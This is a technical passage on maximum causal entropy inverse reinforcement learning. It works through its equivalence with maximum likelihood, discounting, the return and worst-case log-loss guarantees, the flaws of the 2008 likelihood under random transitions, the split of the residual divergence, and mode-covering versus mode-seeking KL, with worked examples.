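Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a more general version of the link between MCE IRL and maximum likelihood, which holds for any class $\mathcal{R}$ of bounded rewards, linear or not. MCE IRL chooses the reward in $\mathcal{R}$ that minimises how far the demonstrator's expected reward falls below the highest achievable sum of reward and entropy. Maximum likelihood instead chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrator's actions most likely. The two problems are equivalent at the population level, meaning with unlimited demonstrations. One loss is $\beta$ times the other, where $\beta$ is the noise level of the soft-optimal model and equals one in the equations above.

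The theorem treats rewards that differ only by potential shaping as the same, since they have the same soft-optimal policy. It covers both finite and infinite state and action spaces, and it does not assume that any reward in $\mathcal{R}$ fits the demonstrator. If the demonstrator has finite entropy, one loss exceeds its lowest possible value by $\beta$ times the amount by which the KL divergence exceeds its own lowest possible value.

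When the reward is nonlinear, such as the output of a neural network, the estimator's target is still the closest soft-optimal policy. But Gleave and Toyer point out that the justification in terms of maximum entropy and feature matching no longer applies, although they add that the method seems to work well in practice. The gradient of a nonlinear reward changes with its parameters, so there is no fixed list of averages to match. The loss also may not be convex in those parameters, so a fitting loop may get stuck before reaching the minimum.

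With finitely many demonstrations, the two methods are still equivalent if transitions are deterministic, because every luck term is zero. If transitions are random, the luck does not average out in a finite sample, so the two losses differ by the average luck in the data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with a small example that this can spoil the shape of the likelihood.

Their environment has two states, $x$ and $y$, two actions, $a$ and $b$, and two steps. It starts in $x$, where action $a$ always leads to $y$ and action $b$ leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. The only rewards come at the second step, for taking action $a$: $\theta_x$ in state $x$ and $\theta_y$ in state $y$. The data are a single trajectory, in which the demonstrator took $b$, landed in $y$, and then took $a$. The log loss of that trajectory is 1.29 at weights $(2, 4)$ and 1.48 at $(-4, 2)$, but 1.64 at the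 midpoint $(-1, 3)$. It isn't convex, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The MCE IRL loss is convex for any data, since it is a maximum of linear functions of the reward. This is a good reason to keep the fitting loop as it is, with the environment's known transition probabilities, instead of maximising the sample likelihood directly. Convexity doesn't determine how far sampling error moves the fitted weights from $\theta^*$.

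### Discounting

Many applications discount the future, so that a feature at step $t$ counts $\gamma^t$ times for some $\gamma$ below one. Soft value iteration then multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma$, and the telescoping works as before if the log-probability of the action at step $t$ also has weight $\gamma^t$. Everything in the proof carries over, with discounted feature averages, discounted causal entropy, and the divergence

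$$D_\gamma(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_D\Big[D\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

This is a weighted sum of the divergences at each step, so it is never negative, but for $\gamma$ below one it is not the KL divergence between two distributions over trajectories. Gleave and Toyer define a *discounted likelihood* by raising each action's probability to the power $\gamma^t$, and note that the result is not a normalised probability distribution. In the two-choice example with $\gamma = 1/2$, the projection's discounted likelihoods for the four sequences add up to 1.398. The residual falls from 0.328 to 0.164, although the policy fits no better than before, because the whole mismatch is in the second pick, which now has half the weight.

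In that example, discounting doesn't change the closest policy, because each pick has its own weight. It can change the closest policy when steps share a weight. Suppose a demonstrator picks 1 with probability 90% the first time and, independently, 50% the second time, and the only feature is the number of 1s. Every policy in the family picks 1 with the same probability at both steps. Without discounting, the closest policy picks 1 with probability 70%. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the first pick counts twice as much as the second, and the closest policy picks 1 with probability about 77%.

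## What the fitted policy preserves

When no linear reward fits the demonstrator, its projection can behave quite differently from it. In the two-choice example, the demonstrator repeats its first pick 90% of the time and the projection only 54.5% of the time. Two guarantees still hold, and *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) gives both as reasons for using the method. The projection performs as well as the demonstrator under every linear reward in the features, and it has the lowest worst-case log loss of any predictor that relies only on the feature averages. Both guarantees apply to the soft-optimal policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. They do not extend to an agent that maximises the fitted reward or, when transitions are random, to the 2008 likelihood.

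### Equal return under every linear reward

As Abbeel and Ng showed, policies with equal feature averages have the same *expected return*, or expected total reward, under every linear reward. The projection $\pi^*$ has the demonstrator's feature averages, so

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi^*) = w \cdot \mu_D \quad \text{for every } w.$$

The proof doesn't require $w$ to be the fitted weights, or the demonstrator to be pursuing $w$ or anything else. If a driver's true reward is some unknown trade-off between miles and turns, the projection's average true reward equals the driver's, even if the fitted trade-off is badly wrong.

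Suppose that in the two-choice example the true reward is 1 for picking 1 the first time and $-1.5$ for picking 1 the second time. The demonstrator picks 1 with probability 65% each time, so its expected reward is $0.65 - 0.975 = -0.325$. The projection has the same expected reward, even though its fitted weight is 0.619 for both picks, which is the wrong sign for the second. The best policy picks 1 and then 0, for a reward of 1. Ziebart and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the model matches the demonstrated performance "even if that behavior is sub-optimal".

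The guarantee also holds for a linear reward plus potential shaping. If there is no discounting and the potential is zero at the end, the shaping terms add up to a quantity that depends only on the starting state, so they change every policy's return by the same amount.

For other rewards outside the span, matching the averages guarantees nothing. If the true reward is 1 for repeating the first pick and 0 otherwise, the demonstrator earns 0.9 and the projection earns 0.545. A researcher who suspected that repetition mattered could add it as a third feature, and in this small example the model would then fit the demonstrator exactly.

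With discounting, the match holds only at the discount factor used for fitting. For the demonstrator who picks 1 with probability 90% and then 50%, with the number of 1s as the only feature, fitting with $\gamma = 1/2$ gives a policy that picks 1 about 77% of the time at each step. The demonstrator and the fitted policy then have the same average discounted number of 1s, 1.15. Without discounting, the demonstrator averages 1.40 ones per trajectory and the fitted policy averages 1.53, so someone who values both picks equally would value the two policies differently.

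Feature matching can also be described as a game. The learner chooses a policy, an opponent chooses a reward from some class, and the learner loses the difference between the demonstrator's return and its own. If the class consists of linear rewards, a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature averages loses nothing, whichever reward the opponent chooses. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this game when the learner cannot reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, for instance because a humanoid robot moves differently from a person. The learner may then be unable to match the demonstrator's averages, so it may have to lose something and tries to lose as little as possible. The paper still assumes that the true reward belongs to the chosen class.

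### Maximising the fitted reward

People often infer a reward so that a planner can maximise it. The return guarantee does not cover this use. In the two-choice example, both fitted weights are positive, so the maximising agent picks 1 both times. Under the true weights $(1, -1.5)$ it earns $-0.5$, worse than the $-0.325$ that the demonstrator and the projection earn.

Maximising moves the feature averages from $(0.65, 0.65)$ to $(1, 1)$, so for true weights $(w_1, w_2)$ it changes the return by

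$$0.35\,(w_1 + w_2).$$

With true weights $(1, 1)$ this would be an improvement, from 1.3 to 2. The change is never negative under the fitted weights, since the agent maximises the fitted reward, but it can have either sign under the true weights when the demonstrator is misspecified. If the demonstrator were soft-optimal for the true reward, the fitted and true weights would rank policies the same way, so maximising the fitted reward could not lower the true reward.

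Reducing the noise can lower the true return even without full maximisation. Doubling the fitted weights, which halves the noise, raises the probability of picking 1 from 65% to 77.5% and lowers the true return from $-0.325$ to $-0.388$. So someone who wants the guarantee should run the fitted policy with its noise left in, even though the noise looks like a defect.

Ziebart and colleagues describe an important exception. When the environment is linear with Gaussian noise and costs are quadratic, the optimal controller for the fitted cost does at least as well as the demonstrator under the true cost. For example, suppose a driver chooses a single speed, the features are the speed and its square, and the driver's speeds average 60 km/h with a standard deviation of 5. The soft-optimal policy is a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and the fitted reward is highest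 at 60. If the true cost is the squared distance from 50, the driver and the soft-optimal policy both have an expected cost of $10^2 + 5^2 = 125$, while an agent that always chooses 60 has a cost of 100. The fitted reward still has the wrong target speed, but removing the noise lowers the expected cost by 25 whatever the true target is.

The same argument works over many steps. In such an environment, the soft-optimal controller is the optimal one plus random disturbances that average to zero, and these can only add to a convex quadratic cost. With discrete choices, removing the noise also changes the average choice, as it did when 65% became 100%.

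### The lowest worst-case log loss

Many policies match the demonstrator's feature averages $\mu_D$, and the second guarantee gives a reason to prefer the projection. Suppose a predictor knows the environment and $\mu_D$, and must state a probability for each action before seeing it. An adversary may choose any demonstrator with those averages. The predictor's loss is the expected total of $-\ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. Predicting with the projection minimizes the largest possible loss.

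Ziebart and colleagues proved this in 2010 for actions that alternate with random events. They extended a result for single predictions from Grünwald and Dawid's *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004), which traces the idea back at least to Topsøe's 1979 work. The proof has two steps.

The telescoping argument from the previous section gives the projection's loss on any demonstrator with averages $\mu_D$:

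$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[-\sum_t \ln \pi^*_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = V_0(\theta^*) - \theta^* \cdot \mu_D.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every demonstrator the adversary may choose. One of them is $\pi^*$ itself, for which the loss is its causal entropy $H(\pi^*)$, so the loss is $H(\pi^*)$ for all of them. Grünwald and Dawid call a predictor with this property an "equalizer rule".

Now take any other predictor $\pi$. If the adversary chooses $\pi^*$ as the demonstrator, the loss of $\pi$ is

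$$H(\pi^*) + D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi),$$

which is larger than $H(\pi^*)$ unless $\pi$ makes the same predictions. So the worst case for $\pi$ is worse than the worst case for the projection.

In the two-choice example, the projection's loss is 1.295 nats for every demonstrator who picks 1 with probability 65% each time. The table compares the projection with two other predictors. The "switching" demonstrator repeats a choice as rarely as the averages allow: it picks 1 twice 30% of the time, 1 then 0 35% of the time, 0 then 1 35% of the time, and never 0 twice.

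| Predictor | Loss on the repeating demonstrator | Loss on independent picks | Loss on the switching demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.295 | 1.295 | 1.295 |
| The repeating demonstrator's own policy | 0.967 | 1.726 | 2.250 |
| Fair coin for each pick | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

An exact copy of the repeating demonstrator predicts that demonstrator best but does poorly on others with the same averages. The fair coin is as reliable as the projection, but its loss is always higher because it doesn't use the averages.

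The competing predictors can be anything, including policies outside the model family and policies that remember the past. The result about KL divergence compared the projection only with other members of the family, but for the actual demonstrator rather than the worst one. A researcher with plenty of trajectories knows more than the feature averages and can see that this demonstrator repeats itself, so protection against a switching demonstrator has little value for that researcher.

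Another possible objective is to minimise the worst-case KL divergence, which counts only the extra loss compared with a perfect predictor. Grünwald and Dawid note that this objective is more natural in many statistical problems. It leads to a different predictor: in the two-choice example, the projection's largest extra loss is 0.65 nats, which occurs when the demonstrator always repeats its first pick, while a predictor that assigns 49% probability to two 1s, 19% to two 0s and 16% to each mixed sequence has a largest extra loss of only 0.40 nats. This predictor also has the right feature averages, but its second pick depends on the first, so it lies outside the model family.

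Grünwald and Dawid say they neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and that minimax methods have problems of their own. They show that other loss functions lead to other kinds of entropy and other families of distributions. The theorem is therefore a good argument for the projection if log loss matters and the averages are all one knows, and a weaker one otherwise.

### A gamble that the 2008 likelihood misreads

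Both guarantees require the fitted policy to have the right feature averages in the real environment. When transitions are random, a policy fitted with the 2008 likelihood can miss those averages, because the likelihood matches them partly by changing the odds of the random outcomes, as in the jammed shortcut example.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a safe action that pays 0 and a gamble that leads with equal probability to a state paying $+2$ or a state paying $-1$. The only feature is the payment. The demonstrator gambles 70% of the time. A gamble pays 0.5 on average, so the demonstrator's average payment is 0.35.

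In MCE IRL, gambling has a soft value of $0.5\,\theta$ and the safe action has a value of 0. Matching the average requires odds of 7 to 3 in favour of gambling, so $\theta = 2\ln(7/3) = 1.69$. The fitted policy gambles 70% of the time and earns 0.35.

Under the 2008 likelihood, the safe action, a win and a loss have relative weights

$$1, \qquad \tfrac12 e^{2\theta}, \qquad \tfrac12 e^{-\theta}.$$

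These give an average payment of 0.35 at $\theta \approx 0.08$, where the probability of gambling is only 51%. The model reaches the right average because the weight multiplies the odds of winning a gamble by $e^{3\theta} \approx 1.28$, so its gambles win 56% of the time. In the real environment gambles win half the time, so the policy earns 0.256, about a quarter less than the demonstrator. Its log loss on the demonstrator's choices is 0.684 nats, compared with 0.611 for MCE IRL and 0.693 for a coin toss.

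A larger weight would make the policy gamble more often, but it would also tilt the odds further and push the model's average above 0.35. The fitted policy therefore depends little on what the demonstrator does. The 2008 likelihood gives a policy that gambles 54% of the time when the demonstrator always gambles and 49% of the time when the demonstrator never does.

The formula above is an approximation that Ziebart and colleagues derived in 2008 from a more complicated distribution, by assuming that the randomness of transitions has a limited effect on behaviour. The original distribution is obtained by drawing the result of every possible action in advance, applying the deterministic model to the resulting environment, and averaging over the draws. Using it does not solve the problem, because the modelled demonstrator chooses as if it already knew the draw. In the example, the fitted weight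 is 0.16, and the model gambles 58% of the time when the gamble would win and 46% of the time when it would lose. A real policy can't depend on an outcome that hasn't happened yet. If it gambled 52% of the time regardless, it would earn 0.26.

| Method | Fitted weight | Chance of gambling | Chance that a gamble wins, in the model | Average payment in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE IRL | 1.69 | 70% | 50% | 0.350 |
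| 2008 distribution before the approximation | 0.16 | 52% | 56% | 0.260 |
| 2008 likelihood | 0.08 | 51% | 56% | 0.256 |

The minimax theorem fails for the same reason. Ziebart and colleagues remarked in 2010 that its guarantee does not apply to methods that maximise a different entropy and then average over the future.

The consequences are worse when a bad outcome is very bad. In RiskyPath, an example Gleave and Toyer simplified from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a state worth $-100$ the other half. They note that the 2008 model would favour the shortcut if the discount factor is small enough, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. Even without discounting, if each reward counts once on arrival, the shortcut has half the weight of the safe path, so the model takes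 it a third of the time. That policy averages about $-16$ per trip. The soft-optimal agent of MCE IRL almost never takes the shortcut, because the shortcut's expected value includes half of the $-100$.

### What the 2008 model is the answer to

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) give an exact justification for the 2008 likelihood in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that, among all distributions over trajectories with the required feature averages, it has the smallest KL divergence from the environment's own transition probabilities. They regard this as an improvement on the heuristic 2008 derivation, and mathematically it is. But the minimisation can change the transitions as well as the actions. In the gamble, under the minimising distribution with an average of 0.35, the agent gambles slightly more than half the time and wins slightly more than half of those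 gambles. This is sensible if the odds are uncertain, but the method assumes that the transition probabilities are known.

The tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the same difficulty in planning and addresses it with variational inference. It holds the transitions at their true probabilities so that only the policy can vary, which gives the same soft value equations that MCE IRL uses.

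### The algorithm printed in the 2008 paper

The algorithm in the 2008 paper does not maximise the paper's likelihood. Its backward pass computes action probabilities from the likelihood, including the tilted outcomes, but its forward pass runs those probabilities through the true transitions to get the feature averages. The fitting loop therefore stops only when the policy's feature averages in the real environment match the demonstrator's.

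For the demonstrator who gambles 70% of the time, this does restore the match. The backward pass gives gambling a weight of $\tfrac12 e^{2\theta} + \tfrac12 e^{-\theta}$ relative to the safe action. This equals 7/3 at $\theta \approx 0.715$, where the policy gambles 70% of the time and earns 0.35. A loop that starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes small steps converges to this value of $\theta$.

The repair is not reliable, though. The policy gambles more when $\theta$ is large and also when it is very negative, because the modelled agent is equally optimistic about whichever outcome it likes, winning or losing. So a second value, $\theta \approx -1.53$, matches the same demonstrator. The policy also gambles at least 48.6% of the time, whatever the value of $\theta$. Suppose a cautious demonstrator gambles only 30% of the time. The policy always earns too much, so the loop keeps lowering $\theta$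 forever. Past a certain point this makes the policy gamble more, and in the limit it always gambles. MCE IRL can fit this demonstrator, at $\theta = -1.69$.

Snoswell and colleagues also noticed that the algorithm does not match the likelihood, and say that the original authors confirmed it. Their proof uses an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. The algorithm then computes equal visits to all states whatever the reward, but under the likelihood the high-reward states have more visits. The algorithm's feature averages, which they call incorrect, give the wrong gradient of the likelihood but are correct for the environment, since no policy there can visit one state more than another.

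They then wrote an algorithm that computes the likelihood's gradient exactly, and tested it on demonstrations from optimal policies in FrozenLake, a 16-state grid with random transitions. They measured the value lost, summed over all states, by acting optimally for the learned reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the average loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for its 2010 revision by Ziebart and colleagues.

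This is good evidence that the mismatch between the two passes can do serious damage, but it does not show that the 2008 likelihood preserves the demonstrator's return, because the test scored an agent that maximises the learned reward and did not include MCE IRL. Tilted transitions still seem to matter. The optimal policies reached the goal in only about 82% of episodes, and the exact algorithm's error did not fall to zero as demonstrations accumulated. The error did fall to zero when Snoswell and colleagues kept only the successful episodes. Discarding failures makes the transitions in the data more favourable than the real ones, which matches the likelihood's assumption about a demonstrator who values the goal.

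A small change to the backward pass turns the 2008 algorithm into MCE IRL, and the forward pass can stay the same. The 2008 backward pass exponentiates the values of the possible next states and then takes their ordinary average. MCE IRL averages the values first and then exponentiates, which gives the geometric average of the exponentiated values. In the gamble, this replaces $\tfrac12 e^{2\theta} + \tfrac12 e^{-\theta}$ with $e^{\theta/2}$, which always increases with $\theta$, from zero to infinity, so exactly one weight fits any demonstrator who sometimes gambles and sometimes does not.

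## What the fitted policy discards

MCE IRL uses no information about the demonstrator except its feature averages, so two demonstrators with equal averages in the same environment get the same fitted policy, even if a few trajectories would be enough to tell them apart.

The repeating and switching demonstrators from the two-choice example are such a pair. The first makes the same pick twice 90% of the time and the second 30%, but they share a projection, which repeats its pick 54.5% of the time. Their residual divergences are 0.328 and 0.199 nats, respectively. The fitting loop doesn't compute these values, because they depend on the demonstrators' entropies.

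The projection still has correlations, a spread, and a frequency for every action in every state, but it takes only the feature averages from the demonstrator. The rest follows from those averages, the environment and maximising entropy, so it matches the demonstrator only if the demonstrator is as random as its averages allow.

### Splitting the residual

The residual divergence has two sources. The demonstrator's actions may depend on things that the current state does not record, and they may depend on the current state in a way that the features cannot express.

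Write $h_t$ for the history up to and including the arrival in state $s_t$, and $\pi_D(a_t \mid h_t)$ for the demonstrator's action probabilities given that history. Averaging over all the ways in which the demonstrator reaches a state gives a policy without memory:

$$\bar\pi_t(a \mid s) = P_D(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

This policy takes every action in every state exactly as often as the demonstrator does. Both begin in the same starting state. If their state frequencies match at step $t$, their action frequencies in each state match too, and because the environment's transition probabilities are the same for both, their state frequencies also match at step $t+1$. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a general version that covers infinite state and action spaces.

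Now insert $\bar\pi$ between the demonstrator and the projection:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_D(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi^*_t(a_t \mid s_t)} = \ln\frac{\pi_D(a_t \mid h_t)}{\bar\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)} + \ln\frac{\bar\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^*_t(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Average over the demonstrator's trajectories and add up the steps. The left-hand side becomes the residual divergence. The first term on the right becomes a sum of *conditional mutual informations* $I(a_t; h_t \mid s_t)$, each of which is the expected improvement in log loss from predicting an action with the history as well as the state. The second term involves only the current state and action. Since $\bar\pi$ produces these as often as the demonstrator does, its average is the divergence from $\bar\pi$ to the projection. So

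$$D(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_t I(a_t; h_t \mid s_t) + D(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

We call the sum the history part and the last term the feature part. Neither can be negative. The entropy-gap formula also applies to $\bar\pi$, because $\bar\pi$ has the demonstrator's feature averages. So the history part equals $H(\bar\pi) - H(\pi_D)$ and the feature part equals $H(\pi^*) - H(\bar\pi)$.

Laroche and his co-authors give an example in which the history part can be large. A single state has two actions, which continue or end the trajectory. Suppose the demonstrator always continues three times and then stops, and the model's policies can't depend on time. The memoryless policy with the same action frequencies continues with probability 3/4. It also continues three times on average, but its trajectories vary in length, and only $(3/4)^3 \times 1/4$ of them, about 10.5%, have the demonstrator's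 length. If the number of continuations is the only feature, this policy belongs to the model family, with a weight of $\ln(3/4)$. The residual is therefore $-\ln 0.105 = 2.25$ nats, all of which comes from the demonstrator's dependence on elapsed time.

The feature part vanishes if the features are rich enough, for instance if every state-action pair has its own feature at every step. But a richer reward cannot reduce the history part if the reward still depends only on the current state and action.

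### Where the 0.328 nats come from

In the two-choice example as first described, the second state records the first pick. The demonstrator's second pick depends only on that state, so the history part is zero. The whole residual comes from the second pick, where the projection picks 1 with probability 65% regardless of the first pick, while the demonstrator picks 1 with probability 92% after a 1 and 14% after a 0. The mismatch after a 0 contributes more to the residual (0.193 nats) than the mismatch after a 1 (0.135 nats), even though the demonstrator starts with a 0 only 35% of the time.

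If the second state does not record the first pick, the memoryless policy $\bar\pi$ makes two independent picks and equals the projection. The feature part is then zero, and the same 0.328 nats are the mutual information between the picks.

| Second state records the first pick | Features | History part (nats) | Feature part (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The two picks | 0.328 | 0 |
| Yes | The two picks | 0 | 0.328 |
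| Yes | The two picks and their product | 0 | 0 |

Recording more in the state improves the fit only if the researcher also adds a feature that uses the new information. Without such a feature, the reward doesn't depend on that information, so neither does the soft-optimal policy, and the loss only moves from one column to the other. The product of the two picks is a feature that helps, but it can be a feature of the second state and action only if that state includes the first pick.

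With the product added, the family contains every distribution that gives all four sequences positive probability, so the fit is exact. The weight on the product is $\ln 72 = 4.28$. The weights on the separate picks both fall from $+0.62$ to $-1.79$, because each now compares a single 1 with no 1s, and the demonstrator rarely picks exactly one 1. Replacing the product with a feature for repetition gives the same fitted policy, but the weights on the picks are $+0.35$.

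### Correlation, context and spread

The demonstrator's two picks have a correlation of 0.78, while the projection's are uncorrelated. This could matter if, for example, the first pick is whether to take a key and the second is whether to walk to a locked door. The demonstrator then arrives at the door without the key on 5% of trips, and the projection does so on 23%. The demonstrator usually gets in and the projection usually doesn't, yet they perform equally well under any reward that is linear in the two picks.

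The projection's feature totals can be correlated. When transitions are deterministic, the covariances of these totals are the second derivatives of $\ln Z$ at the fitted weights. The demonstrator's average feature totals determine these weights and therefore the projection's covariances, regardless of the demonstrator's own covariances.

A similar loss occurs when the demonstrator's preferences depend on the situation. Suppose half of a driver's trips are in rush hour, and the driver turns at a certain junction on 10% of rush-hour trips and 50% of other trips. If the reward's only feature is the number of turns, the fitted policy turns there on 30% of trips at any hour, with a residual of 0.10 nats. Even if the state records the time of day, the reward can't use it because it has one weight for all turns. Separate features for turns in rush hour and turns at other times would give an exact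 fit.

The fitted policy preserves a feature's spread around its average only if the features include a measure of that spread. Osa and colleagues give the normal distribution as the maximum entropy distribution that matches first and second moments, which is why the policy fitted with speed and squared speed as features kept the driver's standard deviation of 5 km/h. Suppose instead that speed is the only feature and the driver must choose a speed between 40 and 80 km/h. An average of 60 then gives a fitted weight of zero, and the projection picks every speed in the range with equal probability. Its standard deviation is 11.5 km/h, and it puts half of its probability on speeds below 50 or above 70, which the driver chooses on only about 5% of trips. The residual is 0.66 nats.

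The same happens to the spread of the total reward. In the two-choice example, let the true reward be the number of 1s:

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.81 |
| Projection | 12.3% | 45.5% | 42.3% | 1.3 | 0.46 |

Someone who cares about avoiding a reward of 0 would much prefer the projection. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that such differences matter in finance and driving, where people are often sensitive to risk, and that most imitation methods ignore them. They show that even matching every state-action frequency can fail to reproduce the demonstrator's reward distribution. The gap can be measured by *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In one environment with three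 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the reward distribution of any memoryless policy is at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator's. In the table above, the distance is 0.355.

They fix this by letting actions depend on the reward collected so far as well as on the state. Some policy of this kind always matches the demonstrator's distribution of total reward exactly. The set of possible running totals can be enormous, so they round each reward to a multiple of some small number, which adds an error of at most that number times the number of steps. Most of their analysis assumes the reward is known. This limits its use for inverse reinforcement learning, though a researcher could include the running total of each feature in the state and build new features from these totals.

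### Probability between the modes

Demonstrators often have several distinct ways of doing something, or *modes*, and avoid everything in between. The weekday-and-weekend driver, for example, has two modes, and only the projection takes the one-turn road between them.

The problem can be worse when something dangerous lies between the modes. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury et al., 2019) discusses demonstrators who steer around a tree on the left or right with equal probability. A learner whose actions follow a normal distribution of fixed width steers between the two and hits the tree.

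MaxEnt IRL can do this as well. Let the possible positions be $-2, -1, 0, 1$ and $2$, with the tree at 0, and let the features be the position $x$ and its square. The demonstrator chooses $-1$ or $1$, each half of the time, so the averages are 0 and 1. By symmetry the weight on $x$ is zero. Writing $u$ for the exponential of the weight on $x^2$, the condition on the second average is

$$\frac{2u + 8u^4}{1 + 2u + 2u^4} = 1,$$

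which gives $u^4 = 1/6$ and $u = 0.639$.

| Position | $-2$ | $-1$ | 0 (tree) | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Projection | 6.4% | 24.5% | 38.3% | 24.5% | 6.4% |

The projection matches the mean and variance of the demonstrator's position, and its most likely position is the tree. The fitted reward, $-0.448\,x^2$, is also highest there, so an agent that maximised it would hit the tree every time.

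The minimisation allows this because of how KL divergence is defined. Each trajectory contributes $q\ln(q/p)$, where $q$ is the demonstrator's probability and $p$ the model's. The contribution grows without limit as $p$ goes to zero for a trajectory the demonstrator follows, but if the demonstrator never follows it, $q$ is zero and so is the contribution, however large $p$ is. Misplaced probability increases the divergence only by leaving less for what the demonstrator does. The projection above puts 51% of its probability where the demonstrator never goes, which adds $-\ln 0.49 = 0.71$ nats. Giving one side of the tree zero probability would make the divergence infinite.

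A three-action example from Ke and her co-authors is even more extreme. The demonstrator picks action $a$ or $b$ with equal probability and never picks $c$. The learner can choose among three policies: always $a$, always $b$, or a mixture that picks $a$ and $b$ with a small probability $\epsilon$ each and $c$ otherwise. Minimising $D(q\,\|\,p)$ selects the mixture for any positive $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, only 2% of the learner's actions are ones the demonstrator would take.

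This direction of KL is known as *mode-covering* for that reason, but it doesn't by itself force a policy to put probability between modes. In the two-choice example with the product feature, the projection covers both favourite sequences and gives the mixed ones only the correct 5% each. The misplaced probability comes from combining this direction with a family too limited to represent the modes separately. In the tree example, adding a feature that indicates hitting the tree would solve the problem. The weights would grow without limit, because the demonstrator never hits the tree, and the fitted policy would get arbitrarily close to the demonstrator.

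The KL divergence $D$ between the demonstrator and the projection limits how much probability any mode can lose. *TMPO* (2026), a paper about image-generating models, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that no trajectory's probability can differ between two distributions by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. For the repeating demonstrator, this bound is 40 percentage points, and the projection lowers the probability of two 0s by 18 points, from 30% to 12%.

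Pinsker's inequality is of little use for small modes. Considering only whether the mode occurs gives a sharper bound, because merging outcomes can't increase KL divergence. If the residual is 0.1 nats, a mode with a probability of 5% under the demonstrator can shrink to about 0.3% under the projection, but no further. So the projection is guaranteed to cover every mode, but the guarantee can be very weak.

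### The opposite direction of KL

Minimising $D(p\,\|\,q)$ instead reverses the incentives. Doing something the demonstrator never does now costs an infinite amount, while leaving out a mode costs little. (Machine learning papers often call $D(q\,\|\,p)$ the forward KL and $D(p\,\|\,q)$ the reverse KL, which is easy to confuse with the information theorists' names for projections.)

In the tree example, no policy with finite weights has a finite $D(p\,\|\,q)$, because every such policy sometimes hits the tree. If the family includes its limits, the two minimisers are always passing on the left and always passing on the right, each with a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. Either policy would be safe but would badly misdescribe a demonstrator who uses both sides.

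Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses what this direction does when a language model is misspecified. The training rewards valid outputs and penalises divergence from a starting model, which amounts to minimising $D(p\,\|\,q)$, where $q$ is the starting model's distribution with the valid outputs made more likely. As the reward's influence grows, $q$ approaches the starting model restricted to valid outputs, which would be a varied and fully valid target. But if the trained model can't represent that target, the easiest way for it to produce valid outputs is to repeat a few of them.

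Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which are valid if the first symbol equals the last. In the model, the third symbol can depend only on the second. The model that minimizes $D(q\,\|\,p)$ has a divergence of 1.02 nats from the target and produces valid sequences only about 39% of the time. Because the model is otherwise unrestricted, the whole 1.02 nats is a history part, as in the two-choice example without memory.

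Training in the other direction raises validity to almost 100%. At a moderate reward strength, 97% of the probability is on the sequences 000, 111 and 222, which a model can produce by copying the previous symbol. At higher strengths, nearly all the probability is on 000. The six valid sequences besides 000, 111 and 222 make up about 49% of the target but now have almost no probability, and the target's divergence from the model has risen to 6.3 nats. Dymetman describes the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee, but reports the same pattern for several randomly chosen starting models.

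Such a collapse can come from the target distribution as well as from the direction of KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target may be concentrated on a few outputs, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. A policy that fits such a target perfectly will produce little variety, whichever divergence was used to fit it. Fitting in MaxEnt IRL doesn't raise this problem, because the target is the demonstrator's own behaviour, but training an agent on the fitted reward with very little weight on entropy can.

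The better direction depends on the purpose. Ke and her co-authors argue that a robot often needs to learn only one of the demonstrator's ways of doing a task, which is convincing for steering around trees. But leaving out a mode is a serious error when predicting what a driver will do next or learning what the driver cares about. $D(q\,\|\,p)$ also has a practical advantage, because a researcher can use demonstrations alone to estimate how it varies with the weights. This requires only the model's probabilities for what the demonstrator did, whereas the opposite direction requires the demonstrator's probabilities for what the model does, which are usually unknown.

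A mixture of several policies can avoid the dilemma. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) alternates between fitting each policy to weighted demonstrations and shifting weight towards those the policy predicts well. A further term discourages different policies from putting weight on the same demonstrations. Each policy can then specialise in one mode while the mixture covers them all. Applying this to rewards would mean fitting several weight vectors and assigning demonstrations to each, so a single reward would no longer describe the demonstrator.

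### Rarely visited states

The feature part of the residual is a weighted sum over states:

$$D(\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_t \sum_s d_t(s)\, D\big(\bar\pi_t(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*_t(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

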